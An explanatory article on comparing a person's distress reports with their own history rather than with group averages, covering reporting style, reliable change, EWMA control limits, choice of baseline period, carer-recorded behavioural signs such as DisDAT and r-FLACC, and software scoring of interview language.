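# Judging a person's distress reports against their own history instead of group norms

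## Why a distress report needs something to compare it with

A distress report is anything a person says or marks on a scale to convey how bad they feel. Examples include a pain score given to a nurse in an emergency department, an answer on a depression questionnaire, and a late-night message to a friend. Hospitals, crisis lines and welfare agencies use these reports to decide who gets help and how soon. Researchers now test how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, judge distress from what people write online.

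Distress reports are hard to judge because people describe the same distress more or less strongly. A person's reporting style is their lasting tendency to report more or less distress than others would for the same experience. One remedy, group correction, adjusts a report by the average reporting style of the person's demographic group. The alternative is to compare the report with a personal baseline, a summary of that person's own past reports or behaviour.

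### What goes into a number

In its simplest form a report is a sum:

reported distress = felt distress + reporting style + noise

A distress report can be treated as the sum of felt distress, reporting style and noise. Felt distress is what a nurse or a friend wants to know. Reporting style is positive for someone who words things strongly and negative for someone who plays them down. Noise is whatever varies between occasions without any change in the distress, such as a misread question or a hurried answer. A person who feels 7 and has a style of −3 reports about 4, and so does a person who feels 4 and has a style of zero. Nobody can tell the two apart from a single report, because it gives one number for three unknowns. Averaging repeated reports reduces the noise but doesn't remove the style, which is present in every report.

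To see style by itself, researchers need questions with the same right answer for everybody. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online workers such questions, including one that had them rate the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. Workers who gave high numbers on these questions also tended to give high numbers for their own well-being. Two quantities per person described the pattern well: a "shifter", which moves all of someone's answers up or down, and a "stretcher", which sets how much of the scale they use. The sum above is a simplification because it keeps only the shifter, while a person who stays within a narrow band of the scale reports a large change in distress as a small one.

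When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for response error and differences in scale use, the variance in well-being across their sample fell by more than half. The adjustment barely changed the links between life satisfaction and demographic traits, but it changed several of the links between anxiety and those traits, because people's use of the scale differed more around the typical anxiety answer. The sample was diverse but not representative, so the exact figures may not apply to patients or people in crisis.

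Anyone who sorts people by their distress reports is assuming that they share a reporting style. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) states the assumption for happiness surveys: if everyone turns feelings into numbers in the same way, a higher number must mean a stronger feeling. Whether anyone can compare feelings across people like this is widely disputed, though hospital triage staff do it routinely.

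### People who expect little

A person's style of reporting distress is partly learned. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) brings together research on groups that report less distress than they feel. Military veterans report fewer mental health symptoms than civilians despite greater exposure to trauma, and mothers hide their struggles for fear of judgement. Expectations can also lead people to underreport. People rate their own state against what they think is normal, and someone who has never had good care or a year without pain may set that standard very low.

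The best-known illustration is the economist Amartya Sen's comparison of Indian states in *Health* (2002). Kerala, with near-universal literacy among the young and a life expectancy of about 74 years, had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and medical services, had one of the lowest. People in the United States reported more illness than people in Kerala. Sen explained that schooling and access to doctors help people recognise when they are ill. On his reading, Bihar's low rate of reported illness did not show that there was little illness there.

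Comparisons between whole states can mislead about the people in them. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) instead used individual answers from Indian national surveys. People with no education reported more sickness and poorer health than the most educated did. This counts against the strong claim that disadvantaged people fail to notice that they are ill. A weaker claim, that they underreport their illness, could still be true. People without schooling could report more illness than the most educated and still report less than they have, so that the reported gap would be in the right direction but too small.

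English data give that weaker claim some support, though the evidence is suggestive at best. In *Does socioeconomic status modify how individuals perceive or describe their own health?*, Fforde, Parsons and Oyebode (2024) compared 14,116 people's answers to a single question about their general health with their scores on EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and anxiety. Among people who called their health poor, those in the two most deprived fifths of neighbourhoods scored lower than their answer and their neighbourhood would predict. For women in the most deprived fifth, the shortfall was 0.098 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. But the analysis counted "fair", "bad" and "very bad" as one answer, so deprived areas may simply have had more people who gave the worse of those answers. A second test, which used body mass index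 in place of EQ-5D, found no significant effect.

Surveys that ask everyone to rate the same fictional case measure expectations more directly. *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries* (Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues, 2026) described a plainly deficient visit to a doctor to 18,312 people, and 16.1% rated it fair or better. The share ranged from 6.3% in the United Kingdom to 41.1% in South Korea, and was lower among people with more education or income. *Expectations of healthcare quality*, an internet survey in 12 low- and middle-income countries, found that 53% of respondents rated poor care as good or better. The odds of doing so were 2.2 times as high for people with no schooling as for university graduates, and about 1.5 times as high for people who had experienced discrimination in healthcare. Both surveys measured judgements of care, not distress, so they are only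 indirect evidence about distress reports. In both, people who rated their own health highly also tended to rate bad care more highly, as would happen if some respondents give high ratings to everything.

Suppose a clinic has one free appointment and offers it to whichever of two patients reports more distress. One patient's distress is a 7, but they report a 4 because they have learned to expect little. The other patient's distress is a 5 and they report a 5, so they get the appointment. If the first patient reports little because of past neglect, the clinic is passing over the people whom earlier services failed, and each refusal may lower their expectations further.

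### Correcting by group

If a whole group underreports distress, the obvious correction is to adjust its members' reports upward. Research on self-rated health suggests which groups might need this. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* cites evidence that older women apply a slightly more optimistic benchmark to their own health. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, a study from Indonesia, describes how poor people may report better health than rich people with the same problem.

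In an invented example, members of a group underreport their distress by an average of 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale. The amount varies between members in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Group correction adds 1.5 to every member's report, which reduces the group's average error to zero.

The correction makes some members' scores more accurate and others' less accurate. Ignoring noise, the report of someone who underreports by u points is off by |u| before the correction and |u − 1.5| after it, so the correction helps only if u is greater than 0.75, half the amount added. That cut-off is 0.375 standard deviations below the group's average underreporting. On a bell curve, about 35% of members fall below it, and the correction increases their error. They include the roughly 23% who did not underreport, whose scores were already accurate or too high and now rise by another 1.5 points.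 The typical error across the group (the root mean square) still falls, from 2.5 points to 2.

The share who lose out grows as the spread within the group increases relative to the group's average. About 23% would lose out with a standard deviation of 1, and about 43% with a standard deviation of 4. Real groups seem to be closer to the higher figure, since Benjamin and colleagues found that differences in scale use within demographic groups were large relative to the differences between groups. They also found that many groups gave similar answers on questions with an average answer near 70 out of 100 but differed more on questions with an average near 55, so one fixed number such as 1.5 would be wrong for part of the range even as an average.

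The style problem also affects written distress. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) separates how salient an expression is from how common the experience behind it is. A developer who tells an AI model who wrote a text is making something close to a group correction. Aquilina and colleagues collected 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums, including forums for men, veterans and mothers, and asked people from each community to judge the distress in them. They then had several open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) rate the same posts with and without being told the forum. When told the forum, the models overestimated distress less often and underestimated it more often. On the men's forum, overestimates fell from 27% to 24% of posts while underestimates rose from 12% to 18%, so total error grew. A correction for male reticence should have raised the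 ratings, but the label lowered them. The study measured error against the community's judgement of each post, and nobody asked the writers how they had felt.

Many people object to group correction before they see any error rate, because it judges a person by the average of a category. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* records this worry about medical risk models that include race. A woman who accurately reports a 5 has it read as 6.5 because of how other people answer. The average may also rest on weak evidence. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts how a formula raised estimates of Black patients' kidney function by about 16%, on a conjecture about muscle mass, which delayed their diagnoses and their eligibility for transplants. Clinicians can also apply group corrections that nobody records or checks, such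 as taking two points off a woman's score. According to *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, clinicians are more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated and less credible. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, a study of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, reports that women received fewer and weaker painkillers despite similar pain assessments.

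But leaving the report unadjusted is also a choice, and it leaves the average bias of 1.5 points in place. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give an example from cancer screening. Among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, Black participants more often did not know their family history of colorectal cancer, so a blank entry was weaker evidence of low risk for them than for White participants. A model that ignored race underpredicted their risk. Adding race to the model raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model became only slightly better at distinguishing people who would develop the cancer from those who would not, and Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may fail or do harm elsewhere.

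The reply holds for cancer partly because Zink and colleagues could check the adjusted predictions against diagnoses over ten years. No registry of felt distress exists, so the 1.5 would have to come from fictional cases or calibration questions, and respondents may interpret those differently too. A health ministry comparing distress between regions can reasonably accept an uncertain average, but a nurse with one patient has much less reason to, because the correction may well move that patient's score the wrong way.

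### Ada, Ben and Carla

A person's distress report can be compared with their own past reports without using a demographic category. In an invented example, Ada usually reports 2 and today reports 5. Ben usually reports 6 and today also reports 5. Carla lives in bad conditions and has reported 2 for years, including today. Ada and Carla belong to the group that underreports by 1.5 points, and Ben belongs to a group that needs no correction.

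| | Usual report | Report today | After group correction | Change from own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | +3 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Carla | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |

The last two columns measure different things. Group correction estimates the level, or how bad things are for a person, while comparison with past reports gives the change from their usual state. *The challenges of implementing hybrid baselines* (Just, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two psychiatric patients who both now hear voices once a week. This is an improvement for the patient who used to hear them several times a day, but a deterioration for the one who used to hear them a few times a month.

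Ada and Ben both report a 5 today, so a clinic that looked only at today's numbers would treat them alike. But Ada usually reports a 2, so her rating has risen by three points. Her reporting style, whatever it is, affects both of her ratings equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference reflects the change in her felt distress, plus some noise. Economists who follow the same people over several years use the same subtraction.

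Subtracting a person's usual score works only to the extent that their response style stays the same. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again after a median of seven weeks, about half of the variance in the shifter (how high or low a person tends to answer) had persisted, compared with nearly 90% for the stretcher (how much of the scale they use). Part of a three-point rise in Ada's score could therefore come from a change in how she answers. Subtraction also doesn't correct for the stretcher, so a three-point rise may mean more distress in someone who rarely leaves the bottom of the scale than in someone who uses all of it.

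Ben reports 5 today and usually reports 6, so his change of −1 ranks last, below Carla's. He reports less distress than usual this week, but he may still have been seriously distressed for years.

Carla's result is 0, but a contented woman who had reported 2 for years in a comfortable home would also get 0. Subtracting her usual report removes any lasting distress along with her reporting style. Group correction raises her figure to 3.5, still the lowest of the three. If long hardship has also dulled what she feels, even a perfect correction for style would give a low number. The table doesn't include her bad conditions, so someone would have to observe them directly, much as Sen looked at life expectancy in Bihar as well as at what people there said about their health.

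## How a baseline is computed from past reports

To decide whether a new distress report is unusual for someone, a clinic needs to know the person's usual score and how much their scores vary when nothing has happened. The methods below estimate both from the person's past reports and differ mainly in how much of that history they use.

### One earlier score

The simplest personal baseline is a single earlier score. Ada reported 2 last month and reports 5 today, so her change is +3. Some of that could be noise, and the usual test for this is the reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in 1991:

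reliable change index = (new score − old score) / (√2 × SEM)

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical size of the noise in one score. SD is the standard deviation of scores in a group of people, and reliability is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences between people. The formula includes √2 because both scores contain noise. If nothing has changed, the index falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, so clinicians treat a value outside that range as a real change.

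*A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* (Kwan and Rickwood, 2020) shows how this works with MyLifeTracker, a questionnaire that Australian youth mental health centres give to clients aged 12 to 25 before each visit. Its five questions cover the past week and give a total from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning a worse quality of life. A change must be at least 18.27 points to count as reliable. In one example, a girl starts at 24 and drops to 15 at her second session, which isn't a reliable deterioration because she would have to fall to 5.73. Another girl starts at 36.4 and scores 20, 26 and 21.4 before reaching 10.4 at her fifth session, her first score more than 18.27 points below her starting point.

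Kwan and Rickwood point out that a client who starts below 18.27 cannot show reliable deterioration on this measure, because lower scores are worse and the scale stops at zero. The measure therefore can't flag deterioration in the clients with the worst starting scores. A single starting score also includes that day's random variation. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, so a first score is often worse than the person's norm, and a later return to normal then looks like progress.

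The index also estimates noise from group data. Every client's score must change by the same 18.27 points to meet the threshold, although one client's scores may vary by 20 points from week to week while another's barely change.

### A person's usual range

With more past reports, a clinic can estimate both the usual value and the usual spread from the person's own data. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the past reports and computes a standardised deviation for each new one:

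standardised deviation = (new report − person's mean) / person's SD

If Ada's past reports have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, today's 5 is three standard deviations above her mean. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, the same 5 is only one standard deviation above her mean, which is not unusual.

Dividing by the person's own standard deviation also helps correct for differences in how much of the scale people use. If someone squeezes all their answers into half the range, their deviations and their standard deviation are both halved, so the ratio stays the same. But the standard deviation also reflects how eventful someone's life is, so a person whose distress really swings from day to day needs a larger rise before it stands out.

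Some people give the same answer every time. If all of Carla's past reports were 2, her standard deviation would be zero and the formula wouldn't produce a result. Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, describe this problem for questions about self-harm or suspiciousness, where many people give the lowest answer throughout the baseline period, so standard software can't compute limits for them. The same problem can arise with someone who has learned to report little.

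*Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only* (Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with real data from one healthy participant, who rated their negative emotions from 0 to 100 up to ten times a day for two weeks. The participant's daily averages had a mean of 22.72 and a standard deviation of 4.60.

Suppose a clinic wants to flag any single day when this person's score is unusually high for them, and accepts one false alarm every 370 days on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off has to be 2.78 standard deviations above the mean, or about 35.5. This cut-off can catch a very bad day, but it is slow to catch a moderate rise that lasts. If the person's usual level rises by one standard deviation, each day has less than a 4% chance of crossing the cut-off, and the clinic would wait 27 days on average for a flag.

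### Smoothing the series

A lasting rise is easier to see in an average of several days, because averaging cancels some of the noise but not the rise. A simple moving average is the mean of the scores from the most recent days, such as the last seven. If the days are independent, a seven-day average varies by 4.60/√7, or about 1.7 points, compared with 4.60 for a single day.

The moving average gives every day in its window the same weight and every earlier day none. One terrible day therefore lifts the average for a week and then drops out of it all at once, so that the average falls on a day when nothing changed. There is also no full average until the window has filled. Smit and colleagues report that it is generally worse at detecting small changes than the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which engineers developed for monitoring factory production and which psychologists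 began to apply to mood reports around 2019. The EWMA mixes each day's value with the smoothed value from the day before:

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the day's report, z(t) is the smoothed value, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The series starts at the person's baseline mean. With λ = 0.10, today's report has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The latest seven days together have about half the weight.

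A clinic then needs a control limit, the value above which the smoothed series counts as a departure from the baseline. The limit depends on how much the smoothed series varies when nothing has changed. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes, derives this by adding up the squares of the weights. With independent days, the variance of the smoothed series settles at λ/(2 − λ) times the variance of the daily values, which gives

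control limit = mean + L × SD × √(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets how cautious the limit is. For the participant above, with λ = 0.10 and L = 2.40, the square root is 0.229. The smoothed series varies by 4.60 × 0.229, or 1.06 points, and the limit is 22.72 + 2.40 × 1.06, or about 25.25.

The limit is only 2.5 points above the person's mean, well within the range of their ordinary days. One report of 27 is unremarkable, but it would take many such days in a row for the smoothed value to reach 27. The table shows what happens if the person's reports rise on day 1 and stay exactly at the new level.

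| Day | Smoothed value after a rise of one SD (every report 27.32) | Smoothed value after a rise of two SDs (every report 31.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.18 | 23.64 |
| 2 | 23.59 | 24.47 |
| 3 | 23.97 | 25.21 |
| 4 | 24.30 | **25.88** |
| 5 | 24.60 | 26.49 |
| 6 | 24.88 | 27.03 |
| 7 | 25.12 | 27.52 |
| 8 | **25.34** | 27.96 |

The smaller rise crosses the limit on day 8 and the larger one on day 4. Real reports are noisy, so the actual crossing would vary around these days.

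This method can miss two kinds of change. If a person's distress rises by half a standard deviation and stays there, the smoothed value levels off at 25.02, and only noise could push it over the limit. A single day's report has to reach about 48, more than five standard deviations above the person's mean, to push the smoothed value over the limit by itself, so someone who reports 45 on one dreadful day would not be flagged. A service that needs to catch sudden crises has to check single reports as well.

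The formula above also uses the long-run variation of the smoothed series, which is too large for the first few days, when the series has hardly moved from its starting point. The Montana State University notes recommend a limit that starts lower and widens, with the variance multiplied by 1 − (1 − λ)^(2t) on day t. In the example, the first day's limit becomes 23.82, and the two rises would cross the widening limit on days 6 and 2. The lower early limit also causes a few more false alarms at the start.

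### One false alarm in 370 days

Researchers usually choose L to give a tolerable rate of false alarms. Schat and colleagues chose an average of 370 days until the first false alarm in a person who stays well, which gives L = 2.40 when λ = 0.10. The figure of 370 comes from traditional factory charts, which flag any value more than three standard deviations from the mean in either direction. This happens by chance 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 values.

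One false alarm every 370 days is about one a year for one person, but a service that monitored 1,000 healthy people would get nearly three a day. That rate is acceptable if each alarm leads to a text message asking how things are going, but it would be hard to justify if each one led to a home visit.

In a simulated example, Smit and colleagues raised the average number of observations between false alarms from 100 to 1,000. This delayed detection of a one-standard-deviation rise by only three observations, from observation 38 to observation 41.

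The 370 days is an average, and the wait for a false alarm varies widely. If a false alarm is about equally likely on every day, around 8% of healthy people will have one within the first month. But in the simulation by Schat and colleagues, about 46% of the people whose distress had not changed were flagged at least once in 31 days, even when the limit used their true mean and standard deviation. They attribute early false alarms to the skewed distribution of waiting times, but a skewed distribution with a mean of 370 days would still give something near 8%. Until someone explains the gap, a service would do better to count false alarms in its own data than to rely on the nominal 370 days.

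An alarm can correctly detect a rise in distress that has an ordinary cause, such as an exam or a bereavement. The smoothed series doesn't show why distress changed.

### Single reports or daily averages

People who answer several prompts a day produce far more data than the method needs, and researchers usually average each day's reports before smoothing. Averaging makes a lasting change easier to detect. With ten reports a day, as Schat and colleagues assumed, a rise of 0.25 standard deviations in single reports becomes a rise of 0.79 standard deviations in the daily averages, because the averages vary less. Averaging also reduces the effect of an occasional missed prompt.

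The main reason to average reports over a day is that moods carry over from one hour to the next, while the control limit is calculated as if each value were independent of the last. If successive values have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the smoothed series is about a third larger than calculated. A limit meant to be 2.40 standard deviations above the mean is then only 1.8 above it, so false alarms become more common. Daily averaging removes much of this carry-over.

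Averaging each day's reports means the clinic can check the series only once a day, and a report from one desperate evening counts for only a tenth of the daily figure. Averages also hide swings. Somebody who alternates between 5 and 65 has the same average as somebody who reports 35 all day. Schat and colleagues cite evidence that tracking the spread of reports within each day, as well as the average, improves the prediction of depression.

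The choice of which ratings to average also matters. Smit and colleagues reanalysed the reports of a man who came off antidepressants during a 239-day study and relapsed around day 127. His smoothed ratings of restlessness crossed the limit on day 51. His ratings of feeling down crossed it briefly around day 92, which may have been a false alarm, and didn't stay mostly above it until day 139, after the relapse. A clinic that asked him only about low mood would have had little warning. However, this is one case analysed in hindsight, and the tapering itself might have made him restless.

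### How much history, and how long a memory

A smaller λ gives older reports more weight. The smoothed series is as steady as a plain average of seven days at λ = 0.25, 19 days at λ = 0.10, and 39 days at λ = 0.05. At λ = 1 there is no smoothing, and the method becomes the single-day test. Smaller values are better at detecting small, lasting rises but slower to respond to large ones. For daily averages of mood reports, Schat and colleagues recommend values between 0.05 and 0.15.

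The length of the baseline period is a separate choice and usually matters more. The mean of n independent days has a standard error of SD/√n. For the participant above, that is 1.74 points after seven days and 0.65 after 50. The control limit is only 2.53 points above the mean, so the typical error in the mean is about two-thirds of that margin after a week and a quarter after 50 days.

The participant's first week shows the effect of a short baseline. The first two days averaged 15.48, with a standard deviation of 3.44, which gives a limit of 17.37. That is more than five points below the two-week mean, so the person's ordinary days would have set off an alarm almost immediately. All seven days together give a limit of 24.14, much closer to the two-week limit of 25.25 but still low enough to produce extra false alarms. For these short baselines, Schat and colleagues print higher limits,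 which follow from a version of the formula with 2 instead of λ in the numerator.

Schat and colleagues report that simulations suggest at least 50 baseline days are needed, whereas studies of this kind typically collect seven at most. Smit and colleagues mention good results with five reports a day for 28 days. Few people will have made even that many reports before they need help, so most services that want a personal baseline will start with too little data and have to supplement it with other people's.

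A longer baseline also lets a clinic take context into account. The standard method computes one mean and one standard deviation from all the days together, so someone who always feels worse in winter may be flagged every December. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (2026) tests methods that consider the circumstances of each report and recommends them where the context is easy to identify, as with seasons, menstrual cycles, weekends or location. If a clinic keeps a separate baseline for each context, each baseline is computed from fewer days, and 50 days include only about 14 weekend days. Separate baselines can also hide a recurring problem. If a woman is distressed every weekend because that is when a violent partner is at home, a weekend baseline makes her distress look normal.

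### Fixed and adaptive baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one chosen period. Schat and colleagues use this kind, so reports made after the period do not affect the mean, the standard deviation or the limit. Because the limit does not move, a person who gets worse and stays worse remains above it.

A fixed baseline goes out of date. People move house, grow up and fall ill, and their reporting style can shift within weeks, as the retest by Benjamin and colleagues showed. If someone starts to word things more strongly, comparing their reports with a fixed baseline will show a permanent rise in distress that never took place.

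An adaptive baseline avoids this by updating as new reports arrive, but older reports lose their influence on it. For the same participant, suppose the baseline mean is the average of the latest 50 days, with the standard deviation held at 4.60. When reports rise by one standard deviation and stay there, the smoothed series climbs towards the new level, and the baseline follows. The gap between them peaks at 2.3 points on day 16. The alarm threshold is 2.53, so without noise the alarm never goes off, whereas a fixed baseline would have caught the rise on day 8. A rise of two standard deviations does set off the alarm, on day 5. After day 34 the series is back within the limit, although the person still feels just as bad, and anyone reading the chart could take this for recovery. An adaptive baseline is even more likely to miss a slow decline.

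One way to soften the trade-off is to leave the most recent month out of the baseline. In the example, the baseline then doesn't change for the first 30 days, and the smaller rise is flagged from day 8 to day 52. Another is to stop updating the baseline while an alarm is active, though this doesn't help with a rise that never triggers an alarm. A service could also keep the original fixed baseline alongside the adaptive one and investigate if the gap between them grows. This takes little extra work once the data exist, and it is the only one of these options that permanently records the person's starting level.

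### The reference period has to be a good one

All of these methods treat the baseline period as the person's normal state. If the person was having a bad time then, the calculation still produces a limit, but it marks departures from that bad time rather than from their usual state.

Suppose the participant's baseline had come from a month of crisis, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 7. The limit would be 38.9. The person then recovers to their ordinary 22.72 and some months later gets worse again, to 31.92. That is two standard deviations above their mean in the good period, and a baseline from that period would have detected the rise in four days. Against the crisis baseline, 31.92 looks better than usual because it is below the mean of 35. If the clinic also used a lower limit, the alarm would have gone off earlier, when the person recovered.

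Smit and colleagues describe a similar case. A participant with depression and a history of amphetamine use answered questions for 114 days. Their grandmother died on day 45, and the first COVID-19 lockdown began on day 74. When the researchers used the 44 days before the death as the baseline, ratings of feeling down crossed the limit soon after the death and stayed high to the end of the study. When they used all 74 days before the lockdown, the baseline included the month of grief. This raised its mean and widened its spread, so the ratings dropped back within the limit between the two events. A therapist using the second baseline might have ended support while the participant was still well above their old level. For drug cravings, which the death did not seem to affect, the choice of baseline made almost no difference.

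Researchers can't always collect a baseline during a calm period. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, participants were already reducing their antidepressants while the baseline was being collected. If their restlessness was already rising, a similar rise later would have been harder to detect. Restlessness also fell in many participants, possibly because people tend to rate negative feelings higher when they first answer such questions. A baseline made from those first reports would be too high, so dropping the first few days is a sensible precaution if enough days remain.

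Where outside information exists, researchers can test the baseline period before relying on it. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* compared patients' symptom scores in the baseline period with their scores at other times when their mood was stable. Clinicians' ratings of mania averaged 1.06 in both. Patients' own mood ratings averaged 49.25 in the baseline period and 49.88 at the other stable times, compared with 31.14 in the later weeks of depressive episodes. The mania ratings were also low during depression, so those ratings alone could not have ruled it out. The patients' own ratings can be skewed by the same reporting style that the baseline is supposed to remove, so a person who plays down their distress could pass a self-rated check during a bad year.

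Some people have no good period from which to compute a baseline. Schreuder, Kuppens and colleagues write in *Warning signals for mental health problems in at‐risk young adults* that the limit should come from the same person's emotions while healthy, but that such data are often unavailable. Carla has lived in bad conditions for as long as she has been making reports. A service could set her limit from other people's data, but that would again compare her with a group. If it used her own reports, the alarm would go off only if her life became worse than it already is.

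## Baselines built from behaviour when words are missing or unreliable

The methods in the previous section need a series of distress reports, and some people can't give even one. Someone with a profound intellectual disability or advanced dementia may have no words for pain or may not understand a 0–10 scale. Their carers have to judge distress from how they look, sound and move, and people differ in how they show distress much as they differ in how they describe it. Suppose a man called Owen hums and rocks in his chair when he is content, and goes quiet and still when something hurts. A nurse who had never met him would think he was calm when he was in pain.

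### A written record of one person's signs

Palliative care staff who looked after people with intellectual disabilities created the Disability Distress Assessment Tool (DisDAT) to deal with this problem. The team saw no good evidence that pain has signs of its own, so a list of signs meant for everyone could miss someone like Owen. With DisDAT, carers write down how a particular person behaves when content and when distressed, and compare later observations with that record.

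A later version of the form, the *Distress and Discomfort Assessment Tool* from St. Oswald's Hospice, has one column for each state. Carers circle words or add their own for the person's face, eyes, skin, sounds, speech, habits and posture, and describe pulse, breathing, sleep and appetite. Owen's form would list humming and rocking in the first column and stillness in the second. The form produces no score. When carers notice a change, they go through a checklist of possible causes. For example, a sign that comes and goes every few minutes may mean colic, and one that appears at meals may mean nausea or trouble swallowing. Carers then treat the most likely cause and watch whether the signs become fewer or milder.

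*Understanding distress in people with severe communication difficulties* (Regnard, Reynolds and colleagues, 2007) describes how 56 carers used DisDAT in the routine care of 25 patients, after a pilot with 16 carers and 8 patients. Each patient had a distinct pattern of distress signs, although some signs occurred in several patients. No sign pointed to a particular cause, which is why the form needs its checklist. Most signs were a change from the person's usual behaviour, but some patients showed distress by losing their signs of contentment, as Owen does. Carers can notice that loss only if they know how the person looks and acts when content.

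The carers found DisDAT simple and useful, and several thought it would have helped them in past disagreements with clinical teams. The form gives carers a record they can cite. It is harder to establish whether their judgements were right, because most of the patients had severe communication difficulties and could not easily confirm or correct them. In *The assessment of good practice in pain management in severe dementia*, Jordan (2008) used DisDAT in UK nursing homes alongside PAINAD, a pain scale that fixes in advance which behaviours to look for. One aim was to find out what other kinds of distress register as pain on a pain scale.

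Relying on carers brings in a new source of error, because observers have styles too:

observed distress = felt distress + the person's way of showing it + the observer's style + noise

If the same carer observes Owen both times, subtracting one observation from the other removes both their styles, as far as these stay constant. If a new carer takes over, the difference between the two carers remains in the result. In *The recognition and assessment of pain in people with profound intellectual disabilities* (Goodall, Irving and Nevin, 2024), eight nurses at an Irish disability service said that some people still believe those with intellectual disabilities feel less pain. A carer who believes this will probably record less pain. Such beliefs have less influence on a specific entry, such as "stops humming", than on a general impression.

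The nurses also thought that someone who doesn't know the person might be unable to assess them accurately. Regnard and colleagues found that carers who had known a patient longer did not list more signs, and that different carers noticed different ones. Both findings can be true, since a long list may still contain the wrong signs. But they suggest that several carers should fill in the form together, and that the longest-serving one shouldn't have the final word.

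Often nobody has filled in the form before the distress begins. St. Oswald's Hospice's *How to use DisDAT* advises carers who know the person well to describe the earlier contented behaviour from memory. A team that has never met the person can record the present signs and monitor change from there, but like any baseline taken during a crisis, that record doesn't show how the person behaves when well. When someone arrives in hospital, for instance, a call to a previous carer can supply some of the missing information.

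### Individual signs on a common scale

Hospitals often want a number as well, to set doses and compare patients. The FLACC scale gives 0 to 2 points each for a child's face, legs, activity, cry and consolability, for a total out of 10. Its revised version, the r-FLACC, adds signs for children with cognitive impairment and a space under each heading where parents can describe their own child's signs.

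In *Do we assess all relevant behaviours in children with cognitive impairments*, Messerer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the pain-scale forms of 345 children who had surgery at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Parents had added 1,514 behaviours to the forms. Of these, 207 were already on the scale at the same score, and 237 were on it at a higher or lower score than the parents gave. If the parents were right about those 237, a nurse using the standard scoring would have misjudged the children's pain. Most of the other behaviours extended the scale's existing headings, but 155 fitted none of them, including 62 aggressive acts such as throwing things or hitting oneself.

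The same movement can have opposite meanings. One parent reported that their child stretches out when excited or curious, while others listed overextended legs as a sign of pain. Messerer and colleagues also cite a warning that the r-FLACC may not suit people with spastic cerebral palsy, who often arch their backs or draw up their legs without being in pain. Both postures add points on a fixed scale, but they would not count if observers compared them with the person's own baseline, which would already include them. *Detection and assessment of postoperative pain in children with cognitive impairment* also reports low agreement between observers on FLACC's two movement items, legs and activity, but acceptable agreement on the other three.

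These findings rest on what parents said at admission, and the study didn't check whether the behaviours appeared when the children were in pain. Fixed lists also work better than the argument for DisDAT might suggest. *A Pragmatic Approach to Assessment of Chronic and Recurrent Pain in Children* reports that the postoperative version of the Non-Communicating Children's Pain Checklist, which has 27 set items, detects 88% of cases of moderate-to-severe pain and wrongly flags 19% of children without it. The same review found no evidence that any one scale performs best. The scales it covered included a personalised 0–10 scale on which parents and nurses agreed well (reliability of 0.82 to 0.87). Many children therefore share signs of pain, and individual records are likely to matter most for children whom a fixed list misses or whose disability causes the listed behaviours even when they aren't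 in pain.

Individualised scores also share some of the problems of other numerical ratings. Two children may both score 6, but if their parents decided which behaviours deserve 2 points, the scores partly reflect how each family grades pain. The scores are therefore safer for tracking one child's recovery than for deciding which of two children needs help first.

### Language read by software

Software can do some of a carer's monitoring. It can score a person's messages or speech over time, then use the previous section's methods to detect a departure from that person's norm. How well this works depends on what the scores measure.

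*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) tested ways of scoring transcripts of clinical interviews with 275 people who had also filled in questionnaires about depression and trauma. The simplest method measures how similar in meaning a remark is to a questionnaire item. It detects the topic but captures little of what the person says about it. One remark scored 0.68 for similarity to a statement about a good relationship with a therapist and 0.71 for the opposite statement. A second type of model, which scores whether a remark supports or contradicts a statement, gave the same pair 0.09 and −0.99. A sleep baseline built with the similarity method might show how often someone mentions sleep but give little idea of how well they sleep.

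Depression scores from the second type correlated with people's own questionnaire totals at 0.54 in the first group of 189 interviews and 0.57 in the second group of 86, so the two measures shared about 30% of their variance. Adjusting for how much people said and how far they discussed the questionnaire's topics lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.52 and 0.49. But the speech score for a specific symptom matched the person's own answer about that symptom barely better than it matched their answers about other symptoms. On this evidence, a transcript is somewhat useful for estimating how distressed a person is, but of little use for identifying which symptoms they have.

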